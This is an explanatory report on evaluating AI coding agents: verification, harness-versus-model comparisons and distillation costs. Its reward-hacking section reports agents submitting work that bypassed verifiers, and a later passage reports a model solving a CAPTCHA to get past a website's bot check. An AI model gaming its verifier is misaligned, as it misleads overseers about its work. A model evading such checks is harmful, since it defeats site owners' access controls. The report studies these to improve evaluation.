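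At least two other agents reviewed every change. They saw the change but not its author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors that the compiler had accepted, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also read much of the code and corrected the harness when the agents' work went wrong.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and then broke. In one, release builds left out a necessary line of code that ran in debug builds, so some React projects didn't update properly after an edit. Sumner's team has fixed all 19. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in an installed copy. The tests made it possible to trust a million new lines of code that no one could have read closely in 11 days. But Bun's developers had built that test suite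 before the port, and a new product would start without one.

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, proved that certain software failures can't happen. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that has usually taken experts years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running programs on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A proof can cover every possible input up to a given size, whereas fuzzing only tests a sample.

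According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's formal verification project converted existing fuzz tests into formal statements for Claude to prove. This avoided writing a new specification for each library. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts the proofs at 180 million lines, far more than people could check by reading.

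EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of what the proofs guarantee. For inputs under 64 megabytes to any of the 239 library entry points, the program exits normally without a crash or a memory error on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs don't establish that the program gives the right answer, so an image decoder that turned every photograph black could satisfy them.

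### Reward hacking

An agent that tries to trick its verifier can raise the false-pass rate. Desai and colleagues audited all 1,300 attempts on SWE-Marathon and found at least one action that looked like an attempted hack in 13.8% of them. In 132 attempts (10.2%), the agent submitted work that clearly bypassed the verifier, but none of these submissions earned credit.

How often agents submitted a bypass depended heavily on the model. Across 200 attempts each, GPT-5.5 did so in 26.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. The harness may matter too. Reward hacking was the main cause of 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures in Terminus 2, compared with 24% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex.

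At these rates, a weaker verifier would have made the results nearly meaningless. No agent solved more than 30% of the tasks, so if the verifier had accepted all of GPT-5.5's bypasses, at least 46% of that model's accepted work would have been fake. A company relying on such a verifier would have seen a high success rate even though much of its software didn't work. The damage could spread further if the same verifier were used to train a later model.

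SWE-Marathon's verifiers resisted cheating because Desai and colleagues had an agent look for ways to pass each task without doing the work, and revised the task if it found any, before accepting it. Most companies have probably never checked their test suites this way. The audited cheating rates are still lower bounds, because a model judge helped with the audit and could only find cheating that left traces. Any bypass that both the verifier and the audit missed would have counted as an honest success.

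### Work that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Honest work can also pass every test and still not be good enough. In METR's 2025 study, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the project's tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then examined 15 of the submissions closely and found that none was ready to merge into the project's code.

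Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't do its main job correctly. METR estimated that fixing them would take an average of 26 minutes each. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent's work could still have saved time.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger study with better judges. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by agents without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68%. METR therefore divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

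After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was still 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Based on METR's sample sizes, the agents passed the tests in about 56% of attempts, so about 32% met the maintainers' standard. If every attempt below that standard counts as wrong, the tests' false-pass rate was about 0.35.

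That figure is much higher than the 0.1 in the earlier examples, but it includes work that maintainers rejected only for its style. Some of the other rejected changes broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the original problem. The tests rarely rejected valid changes. In a small check of changes that had failed the tests, maintainers found a valid one for only one of 27 issues.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers' merge rate rose more slowly over time than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence because it depends on which models the comparison includes.

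METR also warns against treating the gap as a fixed limit on what agents can do. Human developers usually revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, while these agents had one attempt and no feedback. A harness could give an agent the project's standards and have a separate reviewer apply them before submission. METR expects better prompting and similar measures to solve many of the remaining problems, but it didn't test them in this study.

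## What changes when the model stays the same and the harness changes

Researchers measure what a harness contributes by keeping the model fixed and changing the program around it. Some of these experiments suggest that the harness matters more than the model. In others, changing the harness makes almost no difference to success but often a very large difference to cost.

### Separating the model from the harness

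If a company's model does better in its own harness than a rival's model does in the rival's harness, the difference could come from either the model or the harness. A crossed design avoids this problem by running every model in every harness, with the same tasks and limits.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran a grid of this kind. The table shows a corner of it, with the share of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 that two models completed in two open-source harnesses, OpenHands and Pi:

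| | OpenHands | Pi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

GPT-6 Astra's average is 11 points higher than Opus 5's, and OpenHands' average is 8 points higher than Pi's. If these two effects simply added up, Opus 5 would score 47.6% in OpenHands: its own average, plus the four points by which OpenHands exceeds the overall average. It actually scores 57.1%. The other 9.5 points measure how well this model suits this harness:

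fit = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average

The two models rank in opposite order under the two harnesses. The corner is the most extreme for these models, so it illustrates the method better than it shows the usual size of the effect.

The results depend partly on the type of budget and the number of runs. A limit on tokens favours a harness that uses few of them, and a limit on time favours a fast one. If each model attempts each task only once in each harness, a lucky result can't be distinguished from a good fit between model and harness. *Finding the Right Fit* counts one run per task, as do many large grids, because repeating thousands of long runs is expensive.

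### Comparisons with large differences

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes the accuracy and cost of many agents. *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, uses HAL's data on 18 models. Most HAL benchmarks have results for both a specialist harness, built for that benchmark, and a shared generalist harness, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialist harness achieved the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so the switch reduced cost by as much as roughly two years of progress would.

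A regression was also used to compare the influence of models and harnesses. It first predicted the log odds of success from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, which together explained about 52% of the variance. Adding a separate term for each harness improved the prediction more than adding a separate term for each model, and adding both in either order gave similar results.

This is weaker evidence for the harness than it sounds. Most specialist harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so their terms are fitted to that benchmark alone, while a model's single term has to fit every benchmark it appears on. The regression also controls for cost, so if better models cost more, it attributes some of their advantage to price.

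Another problem is that the results depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compared harnesses with HAL's generalist, and point out that many would have looked amazing against a baseline without tools. The generalist seems to be poor at programming. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in SWE-agent, a harness designed for such work, and 34% in the generalist. This shows that a poor harness can halve the share of tasks a model solves, though the difference between two good harnesses may be smaller.

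The effect also varied by benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialist harness made every model both cheaper to run and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, the specialist harness helped some models and hurt others.

Better-known harnesses can differ greatly too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyWorkBench*, tested eight models in four harnesses on 67 office tasks that mix languages, such as turning Japanese receipts into an English spreadsheet. Each run had 30 minutes, and a script gave partial credit. These are the scores of four of the models, where 1 is perfect:

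| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.923 | 0.778 | 0.805 | 0.698 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.823 | 0.887 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.815 | 0.794 | 0.837 | 0.808 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.790 | 0.781 |

Opus 4.8 had the best score of all in Claude Code, but in Codex it came behind GLM-5.1, whose score barely depended on the harness. Each score is the best of three runs, so all of them are somewhat inflated. When *PolyWorkBench* instead takes the best of three results on each task, Opus 4.8's gap between Claude Code and Codex shrinks from 0.225 to 0.141. Some of the gap therefore comes from inconsistency, because in Codex Opus 4.8 could often do a task but didn't do it every time.

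*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger grid of ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness was 5.0 to 9.5 points out of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, the gap was 39.2 points, with scores of 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode.

Part of Qwen's trouble came from a simple error, calling tools that Goose doesn't have. It did this 69 times in the 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, and 68 of those calls were attempts to read a file with a tool named "read" or "read_file". In Goose, models have to read text files through the command line, which the other models worked out. OpenCode has a tool called "read", and Qwen made no such mistakes there.

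### Comparisons with small differences

METR measures time horizons mostly with two of its own harnesses. In the simpler one, ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one model call gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. People sometimes object that Claude Code and Codex, which have had far more engineering work, must do better.

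In February 2026, METR compared harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found no significant difference. It estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples for Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% of them for GPT-5.

METR first gave both Opus 4.5 agents 8 million tokens per task. It worried that this was too little for Claude Code, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the time horizon. The commercial harnesses were also at a disadvantage because they are designed for a user who checks in from time to time, and METR's tasks have none. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. METR's preliminary data also suggest that it had already paired each model with the better of its own two harnesses. The test therefore compares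 a commercial product with a simple harness that suits the model. Time-horizon estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between them.

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev found that the choice of harness affected token use much more than success. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. For either model, pass rates differed between harnesses by at most 8 points, or four tasks, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. But tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which was the same with both models. Runs in OpenHands, for example, tended to fail at verification or hit the turn limit.

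SWE-Marathon has similarly mixed results on much longer projects. Desai and colleagues ran each of four models in a commercial harness and in Terminus 2, and no model solved more than 30% of the projects in either. With 100 attempts per combination of model and harness, two success rates near 25% would have to differ by about 12 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The difference in token use was much clearer. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Cheating may explain some of that difference, since it can be quicker than doing the work and was the main cause of a larger share of GPT-5.5's failures in Terminus 2 than in Codex.

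Desai and colleagues also found that 32% of the tool calls in Terminus 2 repeated an earlier call in the same attempt, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Of the 83 timed-out attempts they examined, 63 used Terminus 2, although it was the harness in seven of the 13 combinations.

On shorter command-line tasks, models seem to score a few points higher in their own company's harness. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.5 at 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2.

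This advantage may be shrinking for OpenAI's models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT models always scored higher in Codex than in Terminus 2. The gap was 25% for GPT-5 and 4% for the later GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in Terminus 2, slightly more than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

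### Whether a good pairing carries over to other tasks

A company that finds a good combination of model and harness on one kind of work might hope to use it on the next. *Finding the Right Fit* tests this with five models and four harnesses on three benchmarks: everyday work in a terminal (TUA-Bench), professional workflows (ALE-CLI) and the hard tasks of Terminal-Bench 4. It also tests GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. These were the best harnesses for each model:

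| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | openJiuwen | Claude Code | openJiuwen | openJiuwen |
| ALE-CLI | openJiuwen | Claude Code | Pi | OpenHands |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | openJiuwen | OpenHands | Pi | DeepSeek Harness |

Only Kimi K3 had the same best harness on every benchmark, with leads of 5.6, 6.9 and 11.1 points over the runner-up. For the other models, the best harness changed between benchmarks, though many of those changes could be due to chance. Opus 5 scored only 1.1 points higher in Claude Code than in its next-best harness on ALE-CLI, and GLM-5.3 solved only one more task in DeepSeek's harness than in its next-best on Terminal-Bench 4. Still, models did not consistently do better in their makers' own harnesses. Claude Code scored 7.9 points below OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4, and Codex was never the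 best harness for GPT-6 Astra.

The records of individual runs explain some of the pairings better than the scores do. Kimi K3 often left out a required part of an edit command. OpenHands ends a run when an agent repeats the same failing action, and it ended 48 of Kimi's runs for this reason. The openJiuwen agent has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi didn't make the mistake there.

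Pi sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can block a run until the deadline. This happened in 34 runs. In one, Kimi started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit, and the run produced nothing. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the harness stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the cause and finished the task. GPT-6 Astra usually sets its own time limits, which helps explain why a harness as bare as Pi suits it.

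Kimi's results in openJiuwen call for some caution because openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished agent. Li and colleagues had to assemble an agent from its parts, and on two of the benchmarks they added a message showing the agent how much time it had left. In Pi, connection errors at the model's provider cut off turns in 25 of Kimi's 62 runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and these runs counted as failures.

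A higher score in one harness isn't always an improvement, because the model may earn it by doing something many companies would rather it didn't. In one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out of a website. In three harnesses it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of those runs ended there with no credit. The third harness, openJiuwen, automatically sent the model a message to continue working, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and got full credit.

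### Upgrading the model in the same harness

The reverse experiment keeps the harness and replaces the model. Guo and colleagues collected public results for their survey, and the gains from newer models are large:

| Benchmark | Harness | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 49.0% | Claude Opus 4, 73.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-swe-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8% |
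| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Terminus 2 | GPT-5, 35.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 64.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Codex | GPT-5, 49.6% | GPT-5.5, 82.2% |

The same model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 can vary widely between harnesses. Among the 20 models with results in at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points, and 14 models had a gap of at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores ranged from 59.4% in Google's own Gemini CLI to 80.2% in TongAgents.

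These gaps are probably larger than most users would see. Teams submit to a leaderboard when they have a good result, often after tuning their harness to the benchmark, and the gap between best and worst can only grow as more teams submit. The upgrades in the table also span several model generations, and a single step can be much smaller. With Terminus 2 as the fixed harness, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 70.0% on Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard* (2026) in June.

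A more elaborate harness isn't necessarily better. Guo and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, which has about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% in the much more elaborate OpenHands.

How much a model upgrade helps can depend on the harness. On PolyWorkBench, upgrading from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised the score by 0.126 in Claude Code, 0.086 in Codex, 0.069 in OpenClaw and 0.005 in Hermes. Upgrading from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 raised the score most in Codex, by 0.106, and least in Hermes, by 0.033. A company that used Hermes could have tested Opus 4.8 and reasonably concluded that it was no better than Opus 4.7.

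Among the newest models, the choice of model can still matter far more than the choice of harness. On Terminal-Bench 4, the openJiuwen agent completed 7.9% of tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra. No harness tested in *Finding the Right Fit* brought DeepSeek V4 Pro above 9.5%.

### Leaderboard rankings

Changing the harness can change how models rank on a leaderboard, because some models gain more from a better harness than others. Gundlach and colleagues compared the rankings in two harnesses using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. On GAIA, τ was 0.17, so two models chosen at random had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order was largely the same. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, the models that ranked highest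 in the specialist harness tended to rank lower in Claude Code.

Rankings are especially likely to change with the harness when the top models' scores are close. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 in Codex is 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. When both models run in Terminus 2, Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so neither comparison establishes which model ranks higher.

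Zhang and colleagues cite a clearer case on SWE-bench Pro. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in SEAL, a standard harness, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9%. The same model scored 55.4% in Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points, which is about twice the gap between the first and sixth models in SEAL. However, the Center for AI Safety measured 51.4% for Opus 4.5 in Terminus 2, which is also a simple harness. If the two set-ups are otherwise comparable, more than half of Claude Code's advantage over SEAL is because SEAL is a weak harness.

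The right harness for a leaderboard depends on the leaderboard's purpose. To predict everyday performance, Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the harness that people will deploy. To estimate the most a model can do, they recommend taking its best result across several harnesses. A ranking from a single standard harness shows only which model works best in that harness.

### The binding constraint thesis

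The strongest general claim for the harness's importance comes from Zhang and colleagues, who argued in May 2026 that, on long tasks and among comparable frontier models, the harness is "often a stronger determinant of agent performance than the model it wraps". They call this the Binding Constraint Thesis.

The formal version uses two variances. If B(*M*, *H*) is the score of model *M* in harness *H*, then

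HV(*M*) = variance of B(*M*, *H*) across harnesses

MV(*H*) = variance of B(*M*, *H*) across models

The thesis is that HV is often comparable to or larger than MV. It does not cover short tasks or comparisons in which one model is dramatically better than the others. Zhang and colleagues say that a crossed experiment on long tasks, with models of comparable ability, would refute the thesis if the average MV were larger than the average HV.

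Zhang and colleagues base their argument on control theory. The model chooses actions, but it receives only what the harness puts in the context window and can detect an error only if the harness reports it. A better model may cause fewer errors, but the harness determines how many steps pass before a correction reaches the model, and they argue that a model upgrade can't change this. That claim seems too strong, because a model that puts time limits on its own commands, as GPT-6 Astra does in Pi, finds out about a stuck command sooner in the same harness.

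To test the thesis, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The first harness had no compaction, retries or checks. The second added shorter context and retries, and the third added self-checks, detection of loops and a way to return to earlier states. These are the success rates (in %):

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
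| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The average HV was 18.5 and the average MV was 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped ranks when the harness changed, although three of these reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one attempt in 200.

The experiment shows that a harness can matter more than the model, but the ratio is largely a result of the experimental design. Zhang and colleagues chose the models because they were close together on a leaderboard, and built the harnesses to range from bare to complete. Three similar harnesses and three unequal models would have given the opposite result. The tasks also had a limit of 50 steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that takes hours.

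The scores in *Finding the Right Fit* allow a test with newer models and longer tasks. The table compares the two variances for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the four harnesses that ran both:

| Benchmark | Average HV | Average MV |
|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| ALE-CLI | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 60 | 90 |

The first two benchmarks support the thesis. Terminal-Bench 4 counts against it, even though its tasks, which allow up to eight hours, are the kind the thesis should fit best. This result suggests that longer tasks don't automatically make the harness more important than the model, but two models and one run per task are too few to refute the thesis.

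### Why the results differ

The calculation from the beginning of this section can divide the variation in a whole grid into parts for the model, the harness and their fit. Applied to the published scores, it gives very different answers:

| Grid | Model | Harness | Fit and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 3 models × 3 harnesses | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| TUA-Bench, 5 × 4 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
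| ALE-CLI, 5 × 4 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| PolyWorkBench, 8 × 4 | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Harness-Bench, 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| Terminal-Bench 4, 5 × 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The TUA-Bench, ALE-CLI and Terminal-Bench 4 rows come from the same five models and four harnesses. Terminal-Bench 4 is so hard that the models' scores differ widely, and the model's share of the variance rises from a third to 88%. These percentages therefore depend on the models, harnesses and tasks chosen, and don't show how much harnesses matter in general. In the four middle rows, fit and luck together account for 31% to 38% of the variance, which is close to the harness's share or well above it, so a harness that is good on average may still be a poor choice for a given model.

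Task length alone does not explain how much the harness matters. Changing the harness made a large difference to Opus 4.8 on PolyWorkBench in runs of at most 30 minutes, while METR found no large differences on a suite that includes tasks of many hours. A longer task gives a harness more chances to fail, but the length matters only if the harness has a weakness that the model runs into, such as a command with no time limit.

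Pressure on the context window is one such weakness. In Lewis's experiment, managing the context helped greatly with a small window but not at all with a large one. Many newer comparisons use windows large enough to avoid the problem. The openJiuwen agent with Kimi K3 compacted its history in only one of 63 tasks on Terminal-Bench 4, so compaction can't explain its lead there.

Stronger models seem to be less sensitive to the harness. In Harness-Bench, models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). The shrinking gap between Codex and Terminus 2 is consistent with this. Opus 4.8 is an exception, with both the highest score on PolyWorkBench and the widest range across harnesses.

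Training may explain that exception. Both Opus models on PolyWorkBench did worst in Codex, as one would expect if Anthropic trains its models to work in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such training could give a company an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy, but their data can't show that it does. The rest of the evidence is mixed. GLM-5.2 did best in OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Guo and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 76.4% in an outside harness.

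The measured effect of the harness also depends on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score in Harness-Bench varied by 6.6 points between harnesses, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9.1 points. For GLM-5.3, that share ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode. Yao and colleagues also used one set of tasks to choose a harness for each model, then tested those choices on another set. Compared with using one harness for every model, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and left the average score almost unchanged. This modest gain is a better guide to what a careful buyer can expect than the gap between the best and worst harness.

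Differences in cost are much more consistent than differences in accuracy. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also completed fewer tasks. It made 2,560 calls in Pi and 11,879 in DeepSeek's harness, and each call resends the history. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost about three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full. A strong model can often make up for a poor harness, but it uses more tokens to do so, which success rates alone don't show.

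## How skill at short tasks spreads from model to model

When one model reaches a high score on a short test, other models soon reach it at a much lower cost. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. On one PhD-level science test, a score of 75% cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. The average rate would have produced a drop of less than 50-fold over the same period.

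Better algorithms and cheaper computing probably explain part of the decline. Developers also catch up with one another by training towards the same public benchmarks and by training new models on the outputs of existing ones, which is called distillation.

### Benchmarks as training targets

A developer who wants to match the leading model on SWE-bench knows what kind of task to train a model on. Training on the benchmark's own tasks would make the scores unreliable, but the developer can build thousands of similar tasks from other open-source projects. Those projects' tests grade every attempt automatically, so nobody has to write a correct solution.

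The usual training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task several times, a verifier grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In a common version, the training program compares each grade with the group average. If every attempt fails, all the grades are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. With 16 attempts per task, a model that succeeds on average once in ten tries fails every attempt 19% of the time, and one that succeeds once in a thousand tries does so 98% of the time.

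This problem is less common in short tasks. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't repair its errors, it completes a ten-step task in 60% of attempts, but a 200-step task in only about one attempt in 28,500.

Practice tasks also pass from company to company. Developers call a task an environment when it comes with the software it runs in and an automatic grader. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) describes a market in which the leading American companies pay very large sums for new environments, and companies close behind them, often in China, later buy the same ones at a steep discount. Lambert expects the followers to keep up as long as someone can build environments that copy or resemble the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular average of about ten benchmarks. Keeping up may be harder in law, accounting or health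 care, where the tasks require more expertise and less of the data is public.

### Distillation step by step

In distillation, a student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. To make a student better at short programming exercises, a developer first collects prompts, such as a request for a function that calculates postage. The prompts should cover the skill broadly and be neither trivial nor impossible for the teacher. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that such a collection usually contains around a million prompts and that finding them is often the hardest part.

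The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves its answers, if possible with the reasoning that led to them. A verifier runs each program against tests, and the developer discards the failures. If the teacher solves 80% of the exercises and a tenth of its wrong answers pass the tests, about 98% of the remaining examples are correct. The filtered examples are better than the teacher's average output, which is one reason a student can outperform its teacher.

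Finally, the student trains to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training minimises

*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the student's parameters and *p*_θ for the probability the student gives to the next token. Suppose the teacher's program contains ">=" at the point where the postage rule compares the order with 50 euros. A student that gives this token a probability of 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.51 there. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

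This is the everyday meaning of distillation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes it from the original technical meaning, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If the teacher gives ">=" a probability of 0.9 and ">" 0.1, the student learns both numbers, so it gets more information from each position in the text. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that companies that sell access to their models don't normally reveal these probabilities. An outsider can usually train only on the text.

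The student picks up habits along with skills. Lambert gives this as the reason some Chinese models say they are Claude.

### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A student that trains only on the teacher's answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes. Once it writes a wrong line, it is continuing a text of a kind that its training examples didn't contain. In on-policy distillation, the student therefore writes the attempt itself, and the teacher scores every token. Training minimises the average, over the student's own attempts, of

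Σₜ [ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) − log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) ]

where *q* is the probability the teacher gives to the token the student wrote. This average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. If the student writes ">" with a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives that token only 0.1, the penalty is log 4, or about 1.39. If the student writes ">=", with a probability of 0.6 against the teacher's 0.9, the term is −0.41. The average at this position is 0.31, and it reaches zero only when the two sets of probabilities match.

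The penalty falls on the exact token where the student went wrong, whereas RLVR gives one grade to the whole attempt. That makes training faster. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Qwen3's developers put the cost at about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning, with better results. Hugging Face also lists how other developers use distillation:

| Model | Teacher | Use |
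|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | a larger Google model | training a smaller model |
| DeepSeek-V4 | specialist versions of the model | combining their skills in one model |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | specialist versions of the model | combining their skills in one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | more than ten specialists | combining their skills in one model |
| GLM-5 | earlier versions of the model | recovering skills lost in later training |
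| Composer 2.5 | the same model with a hint in its prompt | learning to do without the hint |

When a developer trains one model on mathematics, then programming, then agent tasks, the earlier skills tend to fade. To avoid this, many developers now train a separate specialist model for each area and distil them all into one student.

The developers in the table used their own models as teachers, so a technical report that mentions distillation isn't evidence of copying a competitor. Learning from another company's model can also be open and legal. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling.

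### What short and long examples cost

Short tasks suit distillation because a single output usually contains the whole solution. A worked proof, for example, shows the student model every step of the teacher's solution. An agent's trajectory, by contrast, makes sense only together with the files and tool results in the agent's context, and its quality depends partly on how the harness selected them.

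Short tasks also take less computation to grade. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one almost instantly, while checking an agent's work may require starting a server, loading a database and running thousands of tests. The agent may also need hours to produce that work, as on SWE-Marathon.

Collections of short examples can be very large. The RLHF Book puts the fine-tuning data for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, at about a million prompts and 500 million tokens, or about 500 tokens per prompt. Examples that include reasoning are longer. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of such examples, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 8,300 per prompt.

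This cost comparison assumes illustrative prices and lengths. The teacher model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with a 90% discount on input already sent in an earlier call. A short example has a prompt of 500 tokens and an answer of 8,000. An agent trajectory has 100 calls, each adding 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500.

| | Short example | Agent trajectory |
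|---|---|---|
| Tokens the teacher reads | 500 | 10.1 million |
| Tokens the teacher writes | 8,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost of one, with the discount | $0.20 | $7.20 |
| Cost of 100,000, with the discount | $20,000 | $720,000 |
| Cost of 100,000, without the discount | $20,000 | $5.2 million |

With the discount, the trajectories cost about 36 times as much as the short examples. Filtering out failed attempts widens the gap. If the teacher succeeds on 80% of the short tasks and 30% of the agent tasks, 100,000 correct short examples cost about $25,000, while the same number of correct trajectories costs about $2.4 million, plus the cost of running the agents' tools.

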